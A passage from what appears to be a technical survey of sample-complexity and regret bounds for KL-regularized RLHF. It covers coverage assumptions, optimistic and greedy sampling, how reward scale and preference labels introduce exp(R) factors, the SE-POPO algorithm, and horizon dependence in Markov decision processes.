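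The constants in the proof reduce the advantage, so a label from the intermediate policy is more useful than one from the reference policy only if D² exceeds about 55. Collecting sixteen times as many labels in the first stage would bring the errors below β/4 and lower this threshold to 2.7. The learner also has to know D² to decide when to end the first stage, and nobody can compute D² for a large neural reward model. However, the model changes only once during labelling, which suits projects where people label responses in large batches.

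Zhao and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with five responses, prompts drawn from the unit sphere in ten dimensions, linear rewards and a uniform reference policy. Splitting the labels equally between the two stages gave a much smaller gap than using them all on responses from the reference policy. A uniform policy already covers this problem well, so the gain presumably came from labelling the responses that the optimal policy picks most. The simulation does not show what happens when coverage is poor. The same algorithm works with preference labels, but its sample complexity bound then has an extra factor that depends on the reward scale.

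### Coverage measured over a KL ball

Zhao and colleagues also analyse a coverage number based on density ratios. Let $C_\rho$ be the largest ratio $\pi(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$ among all policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ρ. With ρ = 2/β, the sample complexity is of order

$$\frac{C_\rho\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},$$

so coverage multiplies the rate again. This still improves on an earlier analysis by Song and colleagues, which used the same coverage number and, by Zhao and colleagues' calculation, needs on the order of $C_\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

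The additive proof fails here because density ratios control only average errors, while the step with $e^4$ requires every error to be below β. For example, if 1,000 prompts are equally common, a mean squared error of 0.00001 under the reference policy allows an error of 0.1 at one prompt and zero at the other 999, even if every density ratio equals one. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a different proof could make the dependence additive.

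$C_\rho$ can also be very large, even though the ball is meant to contain only policies near the reference policy. For example, a policy that gives 10% probability to a one-in-a-million response, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has a density ratio of 100,000 at that response. Its KL divergence is only about 1.06, well within the ball's radius of 20 at β = 0.1. The proof doesn't use most of the policies in the ball, since it only compares policies proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{f/\beta}$, whose density ratios are at most $e^{1/\beta}$ when f lies between 0 and 1.

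### Optimism in place of coverage

Both results assume that the reference policy gives some information about every response. If it produces a particular response once in a million tries, and that response's reward is unrelated to the rewards of the others, D² is at least a million. At β = 0.1, the first stage then needs on the order of 100 million labels, even if the response turns out to be useless.

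*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage assumption with an algorithm called KL-UCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. In every round, the learner fits a reward function to all the ratings so far, raises each reward estimate by its uncertainty, and plays the optimal regularized policy for the raised estimates. Raising the estimates is called optimism, and it is the opposite of KL-PCB's approach, which lowers them.

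The proof is the mirror image as well. When the learner underestimates every reward, the mean squared error along the path from the true reward to the estimate is largest at π*, and this is why KL-PCB needs data that cover π*. When the learner overestimates every reward, so that Δ ≥ 0, the moment inequality points the other way:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^3]\ge\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta].$$

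The mean squared error now rises along the path and is largest at the policy the learner plays. Hence

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta^2].$$

(The published version of the inequality has 1/β instead of 1/(2β).) An online learner draws its next response from exactly this policy. If it is badly wrong about responses it draws often, it soon receives labels for them, and the errors shrink. An offline learner cannot influence how well its data cover π* in this way.

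In the example with the one-in-a-million response, an optimistic reward estimate of 1 at β = 0.1 can raise the response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, to roughly 2%. The learner then tries it about once in 50 rounds and finds out whether it is good. If the other responses have high rewards, the increase is much smaller, but the learner also has less to gain from trying the response.

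The KL-regularized regret after T rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathcal R}\,\log(NT)}{\beta},$$

where $d_{\mathcal R}$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class. This number measures how often new responses can surprise a learner. For each new response, take two candidate reward functions and divide their squared disagreement there by their total squared disagreement on all earlier responses (plus a small constant). Choose the two functions that make this ratio largest, cap it at one, and add up the ratios over T rounds. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum over all sequences of prompts and responses. For K responses with unrelated rewards it is of order K log T.

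Dividing the regret by T gives a sample complexity of order $d_{\mathcal R}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$, up to logarithms. Earlier regret bounds for this setting were of order √T or relied on coverage assumptions. The same paper proves a similar bound for multi-step problems.

### The exact regret for K responses

For a single prompt with K unrelated responses, the general bound becomes $K^2\log^2T/\beta$. Ji and colleagues reduce K² to K and show that little further improvement is possible. Their version of KL-UCB adds the bonus

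$$b_t(a)=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(TK/\delta)}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $N_t(a)$ is the number of ratings of response a so far. With high probability, each estimate is too high by at most twice its bonus, so the gap in one round is at most 8 log(TK/δ)/β times the average of 1/N under the policy being played. Each play of a response raises its count by one, so the terms for that response are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is about log T. With K responses and the other logarithm from the bonus, the regret is of order $K\log^2T/\beta$.

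This sum uses the responses the learner drew, while the bound contains an average over the policy. The two are equal in expectation, but a standard concentration inequality allows them to differ by √T, which would be much larger than the logarithm. Ji and colleagues use the fact that 1/N is small in most rounds. The total random fluctuation is then also small, on the order of the square root of the sum, so the rate stays logarithmic.

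When the penalty is weak, the linear bound on the gap is again the better one. The sum of 1/√N over all rounds is at most of order √(KT), which gives a regret of order √(KT log T). Up to logarithms involving K and the failure probability δ, the results are:

| Strength of the penalty | Regret of KL-UCB at most of order | Regret of any algorithm at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| 1/β ≤ √(T/K) | (K/β)·log²T | (K/β)·log(Tβ²/K) |
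| 1/β ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

For fixed K and β, the first lower bound grows like log T. Earlier lower bounds for this regret did not grow with T, so they left open whether the regret eventually levels off. The regret keeps growing because the learner's estimate of the optimal probabilities improves only at the usual statistical rate. After t rounds, the learner's gap on a hard problem is still about K/(βt), and the sum of these gaps over T rounds grows like log T.

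That argument has a flaw, because the hardest problem after t rounds has reward differences of about √(K/t) and so changes as t grows, while the rewards in a bandit problem are fixed. Ji and colleagues solve this by drawing each unknown reward uniformly from a fixed interval. For every t, one can divide this interval into pairs of values about √(K/t) apart, so a single distribution over problems contains the hard pairs for all rounds.

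### A better rate with a larger bound

Take K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1. Then 1/β is 10 and √(T/K) is about 316, so the penalty is well inside the range where regret is logarithmic. With all constants set to one, the two upper bounds are

$$\frac{K}{\beta}\log^2T\approx 19{,}100\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{KT\log T}\approx 11{,}800.$$

At a million rounds, the bound with the better rate is still the larger one, and it becomes the smaller only after about 3.4 million rounds. KL-UCB satisfies both bounds without requiring knowledge of which is smaller, so its guarantee at a million rounds comes from the bound with the slower rate.

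The constants in the proof make the difference much larger. With a failure parameter of δ = 0.05, the fast bound is about 1.75 million. This bound is vacuous because an optimistic learner with estimates between 0 and 1 loses at most 1 per round, so its regret here cannot exceed 1 million. The slow bound is about 139,000, and the fast bound becomes the smaller one only after roughly 400 million rounds.

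The penalty could still help by round 1,000,000. If the gap after t rounds is √(K/t) without the penalty and the smaller of √(K/t) and K/(βt) with it, as the matching rates suggest, the gaps over a million rounds add up to about 6,300 without the penalty and 890 with it. The fast upper bound is so large mainly because it contains log²T, about 191, where the lower bound contains log(Tβ²/K), about 7. Ji and colleagues suspect that the extra logarithm comes from requiring the confidence bounds to hold in every round simultaneously, and that analyzing expected regret could remove it.

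An accompanying simulation of KL-UCB used four responses, a uniform reference policy and a million rounds, with values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002 as well as no penalty. For each β, it varied the reward differences and recorded the worst regret. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, and more so for larger β. This matches the predicted transition, although the simulation doesn't distinguish between log T and log²T.

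### Greedy sampling

Computing an uncertainty bonus means searching the reward class for functions that fit the data but disagree about a new response. This is simple for linear rewards but impractical for a large neural network. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the learner can do without the bonus. In each round, it draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, receives a preference label, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and switches to the optimal regularized policy for the new estimate. The method is called greedy because it optimizes the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty. Its policy is still random, unlike the greedy policy of the earlier sections.

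Without a penalty, this would be a bad idea. If the better of two responses receives a few poor ratings at the start, a learner that always plays the one with the higher average may never try it again, and it then loses the same amount in every later round. The penalty prevents this. The earlier limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ on density ratios holds for every policy that the learner computes from an estimate between 0 and 1, and by the same argument no ratio falls below $e^{-1/\beta}$. The learner never abandons a response completely, and the reference policy covers every policy that the learner might need to evaluate. The regret is at most of order

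$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(NT),$$

where d is now the eluder dimension for differences in reward. (Ji and colleagues quote the bound with the larger factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$.) The result also covers preferences that do not follow any reward function.

Dropping the bonus thus replaces KL-UCB's factor of 1/β with one exponential in 1/β. An exponential slowdown can actually occur when the learner draws all its responses from its own policy. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.05. If an unlucky estimate puts the better response 0.5 below the other, its probability falls to about 1 in 22,000, and the learner needs about 22,000 rounds to get another rating of it.

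Wu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by always drawing one response from the reference policy. If that policy is uniform over K responses, each appears in about one in K comparisons, whatever the current estimate is. The quadratic bound M²/(2β) then gives logarithmic regret with a factor of 1/β and a power of K, but no exponential factor. The exponential factor matters when good responses are rare under the reference policy, which is also when a bonus would help most.

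Their offline theorem has the same weakness. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, it requires

$$n\ge\frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}\log(N/\delta)}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

comparisons and no pessimism. For ε = 0.01, this is about 12,000·log(N/δ) at β = 1 and about 8 trillion times log(N/δ) at β = 0.1. There is therefore no conflict with the earlier example in which plain least squares overestimated a rare response.

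Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism in simulations with six responses, five-dimensional prompts and linear models. Regret grew similarly for both methods and ended slightly higher for greedy sampling. All the runs used β = 1, where the exponential factor is only 2.7 for rewards between 0 and 1. The results support the claim that bonuses are unnecessary under strong regularization, but they don't show how greedy sampling would behave at β = 0.1 or below.

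### Scoring only the top response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that logarithmic regret understates how quickly greedy methods learn, because KL-regularized regret is zero only when the learner gets all the probabilities right. Kang keeps the greedy learner but measures its temperature-zero regret, which is the raw reward lost by always giving the response with the highest fitted reward. This is the loss of the greedy policy from the earlier sections, with the reward fitted by a KL-regularized learner.

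On this measure, the total regret over any number of rounds stays below a fixed constant. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the loss falls exponentially in the number of comparisons, so on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε. Both results assume that the best response to every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin. The proof uses this margin to show that every reward function in the class either ranks a best response first at almost every prompt or has regret above some fixed positive level. A function with regret above that level also predicts preferences measurably worse than the true reward does, so the chance that it fits n comparisons best falls exponentially in n. The sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

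The exponential decay is the same effect as in the earlier comparison at a large reward gap, where the greedy learner only had to identify the better response. Kang extends it to data that the learner collects with its own changing policy. The penalty does not cause the fast learning here and can slow it down. For pairwise comparisons, the constant in the online bound contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting each prompt's average reward. If B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and more than 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. The offline bound lacks this factor.

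The margin assumption is also much stronger than it looks, because it covers every reward function in the class, not only the true one. Two functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere must agree on the best response to each prompt. If small changes can turn any function in the class into any other, as with linear rewards whose weights range from 0 to 1, then all the functions must agree on the best response to almost every prompt. The learner could then identify those responses before seeing any labels. The theorem is therefore informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidates.

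Kang reports simulations with six responses and β between 1/3 and 1. In every case, the temperature-zero regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. In the offline runs, an exponential curve fitted the loss better than a curve proportional to 1/n, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale. The best response was easy to identify because Kang had searched for a problem in which it always led by at least 0.2, and its average lead in the chosen problem was 1.9. Kang also notes that the fitted reward class does not satisfy the theorem's margin assumption, because it contains a function that gives all six responses the same reward.

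## How do reward scale and preference labels enter the bounds?

The bounds so far assume rewards between 0 and 1, but human raters may score answers from 1 to 5, and a learned reward model's scores can have any range. Let rewards lie between 0 and R. Changing R only changes the units when the data are numerical ratings. With preference labels, however, R limits how strongly raters can favor one answer over another, and the known bounds can grow exponentially with R.

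### Ratings have no natural unit

If a developer multiplies every rating and β by ten, the optimal regularized policy stays the same because it depends on the reward only through r/β. The regularized objective becomes ten times as large, so a suboptimality gap of 10ε is now equivalent to a gap of ε before. The ratings carry the same information, since dividing them by ten recovers the originals.

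The number of labels therefore cannot change when R, the noise, β and ε all grow by the same factor. If the noise grows in proportion to R, the number of labels depends only on the ratios R/β and ε/R. Replacing β by β/R and ε by ε/R in the law for unit rewards gives

$$n\approx\frac{v\,R^2}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},$$

which is $vR^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ in the fast regime. The two-batch theorem of Zhao and colleagues agrees, since both of its batches grow in proportion to R². The coverage number D² is a ratio of squared rewards, so the unit cancels.

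The same reasoning can reveal misprints. In their corollary for coverage over a KL ball, the printed number of ratings is proportional to R/(βε). Changing the units of reward so that R, β and ε all double would halve that number, but the number of ratings needed cannot depend on the units. Their lemma on the error of the fitted ratings has R² instead of R, and using R² in the corollary removes the dependence on units.

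The table leaves out v and constants.

| R | β | ε | β on a unit scale | Labels, R²/(βε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 16,000 |

Switching from a 0–1 scale to a 1–5 scale while leaving β at 0.1 makes the penalty four times weaker (third row). Keeping ε at 0.01 as well makes the target four times stricter (last row).

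The factor R² partly reflects worst-case noise in the ratings. In the earlier example with two responses and a uniform reference policy, ratings with standard deviation s give an expected gap of at most about s²/(2βn), which doesn't contain R. Ratings between 0 and R can have a standard deviation of up to R/2, and the theorem's bound must cover that case. If raters use a wide scale consistently, fewer labels are needed than R² suggests.

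The same β can thus give penalties of very different strength. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with β = 0.1, as Xiong and colleagues did. On one set of prompts, the trained models' average reward-model scores ranged from −6.0 to 0.6. If those scores are the rewards, R is at least 6.6, so their β is at most 0.015 on a unit scale.

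### Preference labels fix the unit

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of $g$ means that labellers prefer the better response with odds of $e^g$ to 1. Doubling all the rewards would square those odds and predict different labels, so the developer can no longer choose the unit of reward freely.

This also makes the same β a stronger penalty when the labels are noisier. Suppose that experts prefer response A to response B 95% of the time, while hurried crowd workers prefer it 80% of the time. The reward difference is 2.9 for the experts and 1.4 for the crowd workers. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy picks A as often as the labellers do. With β = 0.5, it picks A 99.7% of the time under the experts' rewards and 94% of the time under the crowd workers' rewards.

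Because the unit is fixed, a bound for preference labels may depend on R in ways that the scaling argument rules out for ratings, such as through a factor of exp(R).

### Where exp(R) comes from

Suppose a learner compares the same two responses n times and estimates g from the fraction of wins. That fraction has variance σ(g)(1 − σ(g))/n, which equals σ′(g)/n, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Converting an error in the fraction into an error in g means dividing by the slope, so the variance of the estimate is about

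$$\frac{1}{n\,\sigma'(g)},\qquad \sigma'(g)=\frac{1}{e^{g}+2+e^{-g}}.$$

For large g the slope is about $e^{-g}$, and the variance is about $e^g/n$.

| Reward difference g | Better response wins | Slope σ′(g) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2,200,000 |

When the reward difference g between two responses is large, nearly all the information about g comes from upsets, the rare comparisons that the worse response wins. Estimating g with a standard error of 0.1 takes about a hundred upsets. An upset happens about once in 150 comparisons at g = 5 and about once in 22,000 at g = 10.

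For preference labels, Zhao and colleagues use the same two batches as for ratings, except that the learner draws two responses to each prompt from the current sampling policy. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that a total of order

$$\Big(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\Big)\,e^{R}\log N$$

comparisons is enough. (The definition of D² now ignores any bonus shared by all responses to a prompt, since comparisons cannot reveal it.) With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and without log N and constants, the second batch takes 2,700 comparisons at R = 1, 150,000 at R = 5 and 22 million at R = 10. The corresponding numbers of ratings are 1,000, 25,000 and 100,000.

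The theorem's factor of $e^R$ is correct up to constants, but the printed proof contains an error. It bounds the squared difference between two win probabilities from below by $e^{-R}$ times the squared difference in rewards. That step squares the slope of the win probability with respect to reward, so the correct factor is $e^{-2R}$, which would change the theorem's factor to $e^{2R}$. The $e^R$ can instead be derived from the preceding line, which uses the square roots of the win probabilities, because converting those to rewards introduces only one power of the slope. The earlier bound of Xiong and colleagues does contain two powers of the slope and is therefore of order $e^{2R}$.

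### A different exponential: exp(R/β)

The factor exp(R) comes from the labels and doesn't involve β. It is separate from exp(R/β), the limit on density ratios that appeared earlier as exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. That limit concerns the policy, doesn't depend on the type of label, and stays the same when rewards and β are rescaled together.

Either exp(R) or exp(R/β) can be very large while the other is small. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(R) is 2.7 and exp(R/β) is 22,000. At R = 10 and β = 10, the values are swapped.

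| Bound | Feedback | exp(R) | exp(R/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, two batches | ratings | no, R² instead | no |
| Zhao and colleagues, two batches | preferences | yes | no |
| Xiong and colleagues, online | preferences | yes, squared | no |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | preferences | a constant, because R = 1 | yes |

The factor exp(8B/β) in Kang's online bound has the form exp(R/β). A "no" in the last column means only that no such factor appears explicitly. The bound may still depend on one through its coverage number, because coverage numbers based on density ratios can be as large as exp(R/β).

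### When the flat part of the curve matters

A large error in a reward difference doesn't always lead to a large loss. Take two responses with a reward difference of g and a uniform reference policy. The earlier approximation for the gap, combined with the variance above, gives an expected gap of about

$$\frac{1}{2\beta n}\cdot\frac{\sigma'(g/\beta)}{\sigma'(g)}$$

once n is large. At β = 1 the second fraction equals one for every g, so the exponential factor cancels completely. For smaller β the fraction falls as g grows. The estimate of g is poor when one response almost always wins, but the optimal policy then picks that response almost always, and the exact size of g hardly matters. Only for β above 1 does the flatness of the curve hurt in this example. At β = 2 and g = 10, the fraction is about 146.

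Zhao and colleagues' simulation with preference labels is a similarly mild case. Rewards could range from −5 to 5, which makes exp(R) about 22,000, but those of two responses typically differed by only about 2. At that difference, the sigmoid's slope is 0.1, more than a third of its maximum.

The factor can occur with only three responses. Let A and B both have rewards about 10 higher than C's, and suppose the learner must choose between A and B. If it compares them directly n times, the variance of the estimated reward difference is about 4/n. If it instead compares each of them with C n/2 times, the variance is about 88,000/n. A and B both beat C nearly every time, so the labels hardly distinguish them, and the learner needs about 22,000 times as many labels to reach the same variance.

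Chen and colleagues identify this as the weakness of existing online methods. Many of these methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, its responses win nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer show which of those responses is best. The greedy method of Wu and colleagues samples this way, so most of its labels would be uninformative when R is large. Large values of R are realistic. If a question has one correct answer, labellers will almost always prefer it to a wrong one, which under Bradley–Terry means a very large reward difference.

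### SE-POPO

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to compare the current policy with an opponent that also improves. Their algorithm, SE-POPO (short for Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), works in about R stages:

1. The learner fixes a sampler, the policy that supplies the second response in every comparison. The first sampler is the reference policy.
2. For T rounds, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the sampler, and receives a label.
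3. After each label, it refits its policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for the rate at which the fitted policy should beat the sampler.
4. At the end of the stage, it picks the policy of a random round, which becomes the next sampler. The policy from the last stage is the output.

The bonus makes the learner optimistic, as in KL-UCB, but about win rates instead of rewards. Labels measure win rates directly, so this part of the analysis does not divide by the slope of the logistic curve. In each stage, the average win rate against the sampler is below the best policy's by order $\sqrt{d\log N/T}$, up to logarithms and a term proportional to β. Here d is the number of features in a linear model of the win probabilities.

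A lemma then converts win rates into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the response of the learned policy and y′ the response of the sampler. If y is at most 1 better than y′ in reward, then

$$r(y^*)-r(y)\le 20R\,\big[\Pr(y^*\text{ beats }y')-\Pr(y\text{ beats }y')\big].$$

For example, let R = 10 and let y′, y and y* have rewards of 0, 1 and 10. The win rates of y* and y against y′ differ by 0.27, so the right-hand side is 54, which exceeds the reward difference of 9. If y instead had a reward of 5, the condition would fail. The win rates would then differ by only 0.0066 and the right-hand side would be 1.3, which is less than the reward difference of 5, so the inequality would fail too.

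The stages are needed because of this condition, since a poor sampler can lead to a better sampler but not directly to the best response. The best response almost always beats a weak opponent, so a policy with nearly the same win rate must usually have a reward more than 1 higher than that opponent's. Each stage therefore brings the sampler's reward about one unit closer to that of the best response. After about R stages the gap is usually at most 1, and the lemma applies to the final stage.

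Errors accumulate over the stages, and the final loss is of order $R^3\sqrt{d\log N/T}$. A loss of ε takes $T\approx dR^6\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds per stage, and a total of

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithms. This is a slow rate, and the loss is measured in raw reward. The algorithm contains a KL penalty because the DPO loss requires one, but the theorem needs β to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. With ε = 0.01, R = 10 and d log N = 1, β would have to be below about 0.00001. At such a small coefficient, the law for the regularized objective gives the slow rate too.

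Chen and colleagues present this as the first bound for online RLHF that is polynomial in R, and as the answer to an open problem that Xie and colleagues posed in 2024. But with all constants set to one, R⁷ is larger than exp(R) for every R between about 1.2 and 21.5. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million and exp(R) is about 22,000. At R = 21.5, where exp(R) overtakes R⁷, the worst response would beat the best one about once in two billion comparisons. An older bound contains exp(2R), which exceeds R⁷ once R is above about 6.6.

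Another limitation is the assumption that win probabilities are linear in known features. If rewards are linear in known features, win probabilities are a logistic function of those features and generally not linear in them. An extension replaces d with a more general measure of complexity, but Chen and colleagues don't bound this measure for Bradley–Terry rewards, so it might grow with R.

### Tests on a language model

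The experiments in the same paper start from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and run three rounds of sampling, labelling and training. An existing reward model replaces the human labellers. The baselines are iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and XPO, which adds a bonus based on rewards.

| Method after three rounds | Win rate on held-out prompts | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) |
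|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1 |

SE-POPO scores higher, but its lead on held-out prompts is less than one percentage point, and the results have no error bars. The difference is larger on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. But Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to choose the bonus size for SE-POPO and XPO, so it is a weak test of these methods against DPO.

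The implemented version also omits the part of the algorithm that removes exp(R). It draws both responses from the current policy, with no separate sampler that stays fixed for a stage. It updates the reference policy after every round, keeps only one of the bonus's two terms because the other requires slow sampling during training, and sets β to 0.1. No experiment varies the reward scale. The results are evidence that the bonus may help a little, but not about the dependence on R.

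A smaller experiment tests the proposed cause more directly. It runs iterative DPO twice, first with both responses from the current policy and then with one of them from the initial model. After the third round, the trained models beat the initial model 91.2% and 89.4% of the time, respectively. The printed average rewards are −2.63 for the first run and −0.02 for the second, which contradicts the accompanying text. The two numbers were probably swapped, since the main results list −0.02 for a DPO run of the first kind. If so, the average reward rises from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third rounds in the first run, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 in the second. This fits the explanation that the model learns little from easy wins, although responses from the current policy could be more useful for other reasons.

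### Can a fast rate avoid exp(R)?

SE-POPO removes the exp(R) factor from the slow-rate bound for raw reward. For the regularized objective with preference labels, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order log N/(βε) when ε is small, with no exp(R) factor. The hard problem in their proof uses only reward differences below 1/4, where the logistic curve is steep, so we cannot tell from this bound whether the exponential factor is necessary.

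A variation on the earlier two-hypothesis argument shows that it sometimes is. Take one prompt with two responses, and let the better one be rarer than the other under the reference policy by a factor of exp(R/β). Its reward advantage is either R + δ or R − δ. The rarity cancels R, so the optimal regularized policy picks the better response with probability σ(δ/β) or σ(−δ/β). The learner has only one pair to compare, and each comparison adds only about 2σ′(R)δ² to the divergence between the two hypotheses. By the same steps as before, any algorithm needs at least about

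$$\frac{1}{64\,\sigma'(R)\,\beta\varepsilon}\approx\frac{e^{R}}{64\,\beta\varepsilon}$$

comparisons when ε is small. At R = 10, β = 1 and ε = 0.001 this is about 300,000, whereas with a uniform reference policy about 500 are enough.

This problem is easy when the goal is to maximize raw reward, because a few comparisons show which response is better. Under the regularized objective, the learner must also know how much better it is, to weigh the reward against the penalty for using a rare response. So no algorithm can guarantee a sample complexity of 1/(βε) times a polynomial in R for every reference policy.

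The example does not rule out bounds that are polynomial in R apart from a coverage factor, such as single-policy concentrability. In the example, this factor is about exp(R/β)/2, which is at least exp(R)/2 when β is at most 1.

Responses of intermediate quality would also help. Suppose R = 10 and four other responses have rewards of about 2, 4, 6 and 8 above the worst one. The learner can divide its n comparisons equally among the five neighbouring pairs and add up the estimated differences to estimate the gap between the best and worst responses. This estimate has a variance of about 240/n, compared with about 22,000/n if the learner compares the two directly.

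## Do the fast rates hold for multi-step problems and games?

In the bandit model, the learner's choice has no effect on later prompts. Robots, game-playing programs and software agents make a sequence of decisions, and each decision changes the situation for the next. The 1/ε rate holds for these problems too, but the number of samples needed also grows with the number of steps. This extra growth does not occur in ordinary text generation.

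### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. In an episodic MDP, every run lasts H steps. In a discounted MDP, a run has no fixed end, but a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with γ < 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon H, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and H.

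The learner pays the KL penalty at every state it visits. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best regularized total after taking action a in state s, and $V^*(s)$ the best total before choosing an action. They satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

with γ = 1 in the episodic case. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$, so each state looks like a bandit problem with Q* as the reward. The suboptimality gap is again β times a KL divergence, now added up over the states that the learned policy visits. What is new is that a wrong transition probability distorts Q* at every earlier state that leads to it.

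### The first multi-step results

Tiapkin and colleagues were studying exploration without rewards, where the aim is to make the learner's trajectories as unpredictable as possible. They noticed that their method also solves MDPs with rewards and a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. Their algorithm first learns, for every state and step, a policy that reaches that state often. It mixes these policies to collect data, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the regularized problem in the estimated model. The proof applies the bound M²/(2β) at each step:

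$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_a\big(\hat Q_h(s_h,a)-Q^*_h(s_h,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

With S states and A actions, on the order of $H^8S^4A/(\beta\varepsilon)$ episodes are enough. Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that the best possible number is of order $H^2SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$. They also point out that when the goal is only raw reward, β has to be of order ε/H, which turns their bound into $H^9S^4A/\varepsilon^2$. Methods without a penalty need only $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$.

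In their 2025 paper on logarithmic regret, Zhao and colleagues extended KL-UCB to episodic MDPs. The regret is at most of order $(H^2/\beta)\,d\log N$, up to a logarithm of the number of episodes, where d is the eluder dimension summed over the H steps and N now measures the size of the classes of value and bonus functions. Their proof replaces the optimal policy with the learned one, one step at a time. Neighbouring policies in this sequence differ at one step, so the difference between their values is a bandit gap, which optimism bounds by a mean squared error divided by β. Each error in Q is a sum of up to H one-step errors, and the square of such a sum can be up to H times the sum of the squares. Adding up the H gaps contributes the other factor of H.

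This H² can't be compared directly with H⁸ because the two papers use different units. Zhao and colleagues scale the rewards so that Q* never exceeds 1. If each step can instead earn a reward of 1, the total can reach H, and by the earlier scaling argument the bound grows by another factor of H². Zhao and colleagues mention a single factor of H, which is right only if β stays in the old unit. The dimension d usually contributes one more factor of H because it is a sum over steps. The horizon factor is therefore about H⁵ in the units of Tiapkin and colleagues.

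### The exact dependence with a simulator

Liu determines the horizon dependence for discounted MDPs with known rewards and a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. The simulator removes exploration and coverage from the problem and leaves only the cost of learning the transitions. The algorithm draws n next states for each of the K state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities by their frequencies, and solves the regularized problem in this estimated model. Up to logarithms, it needs a total of

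$$\frac{KH^3}{\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}+KH$$

samples. No algorithm can improve on the order of the first term when ε is below about min{H, H²/β}, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier results.

This is the bandit law with v = KH³. Two of the three factors of H come from the scale of the total reward, so measuring ε and β as fractions of the maximum total H reduces the first term to KH/(ε·max{ε, β}). For H = 100, ε = 1% and β = 10%, that is 100,000 samples per pair, compared with 1,000,000 without a penalty. The best earlier bound in the fast regime was of order KH⁵/(βε).

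No samples are needed once ε reaches H³/(8β), the multi-step version of the earlier threshold. When β is larger than about H, the number of samples needed for ε between H²/β and H³/β is still an open question. The constant in the upper bound is also more than 10¹⁷ times the one in the lower bound, so the theorems establish how the number of samples grows but give no useful estimate of its size.

The lower bound uses a hard problem with one real decision, between two actions. Each action leads to a different state, which gives a reward of 1 per step and repeats until it ends, with a chance of about 1/H at each step. The learner doesn't know which state lasts longer. A difference of δ between their repeat probabilities changes the total reward by about H²δ, but with n samples of each state, the learner can only detect a δ larger than about 1/√(Hn). The learner therefore can't detect differences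 in Q* of order √(H³/n), and the log-cosh bound gives a resulting loss of order H³/(βn) or √(H³/n), whichever is smaller.

### Why the factor is H³ and not H⁴

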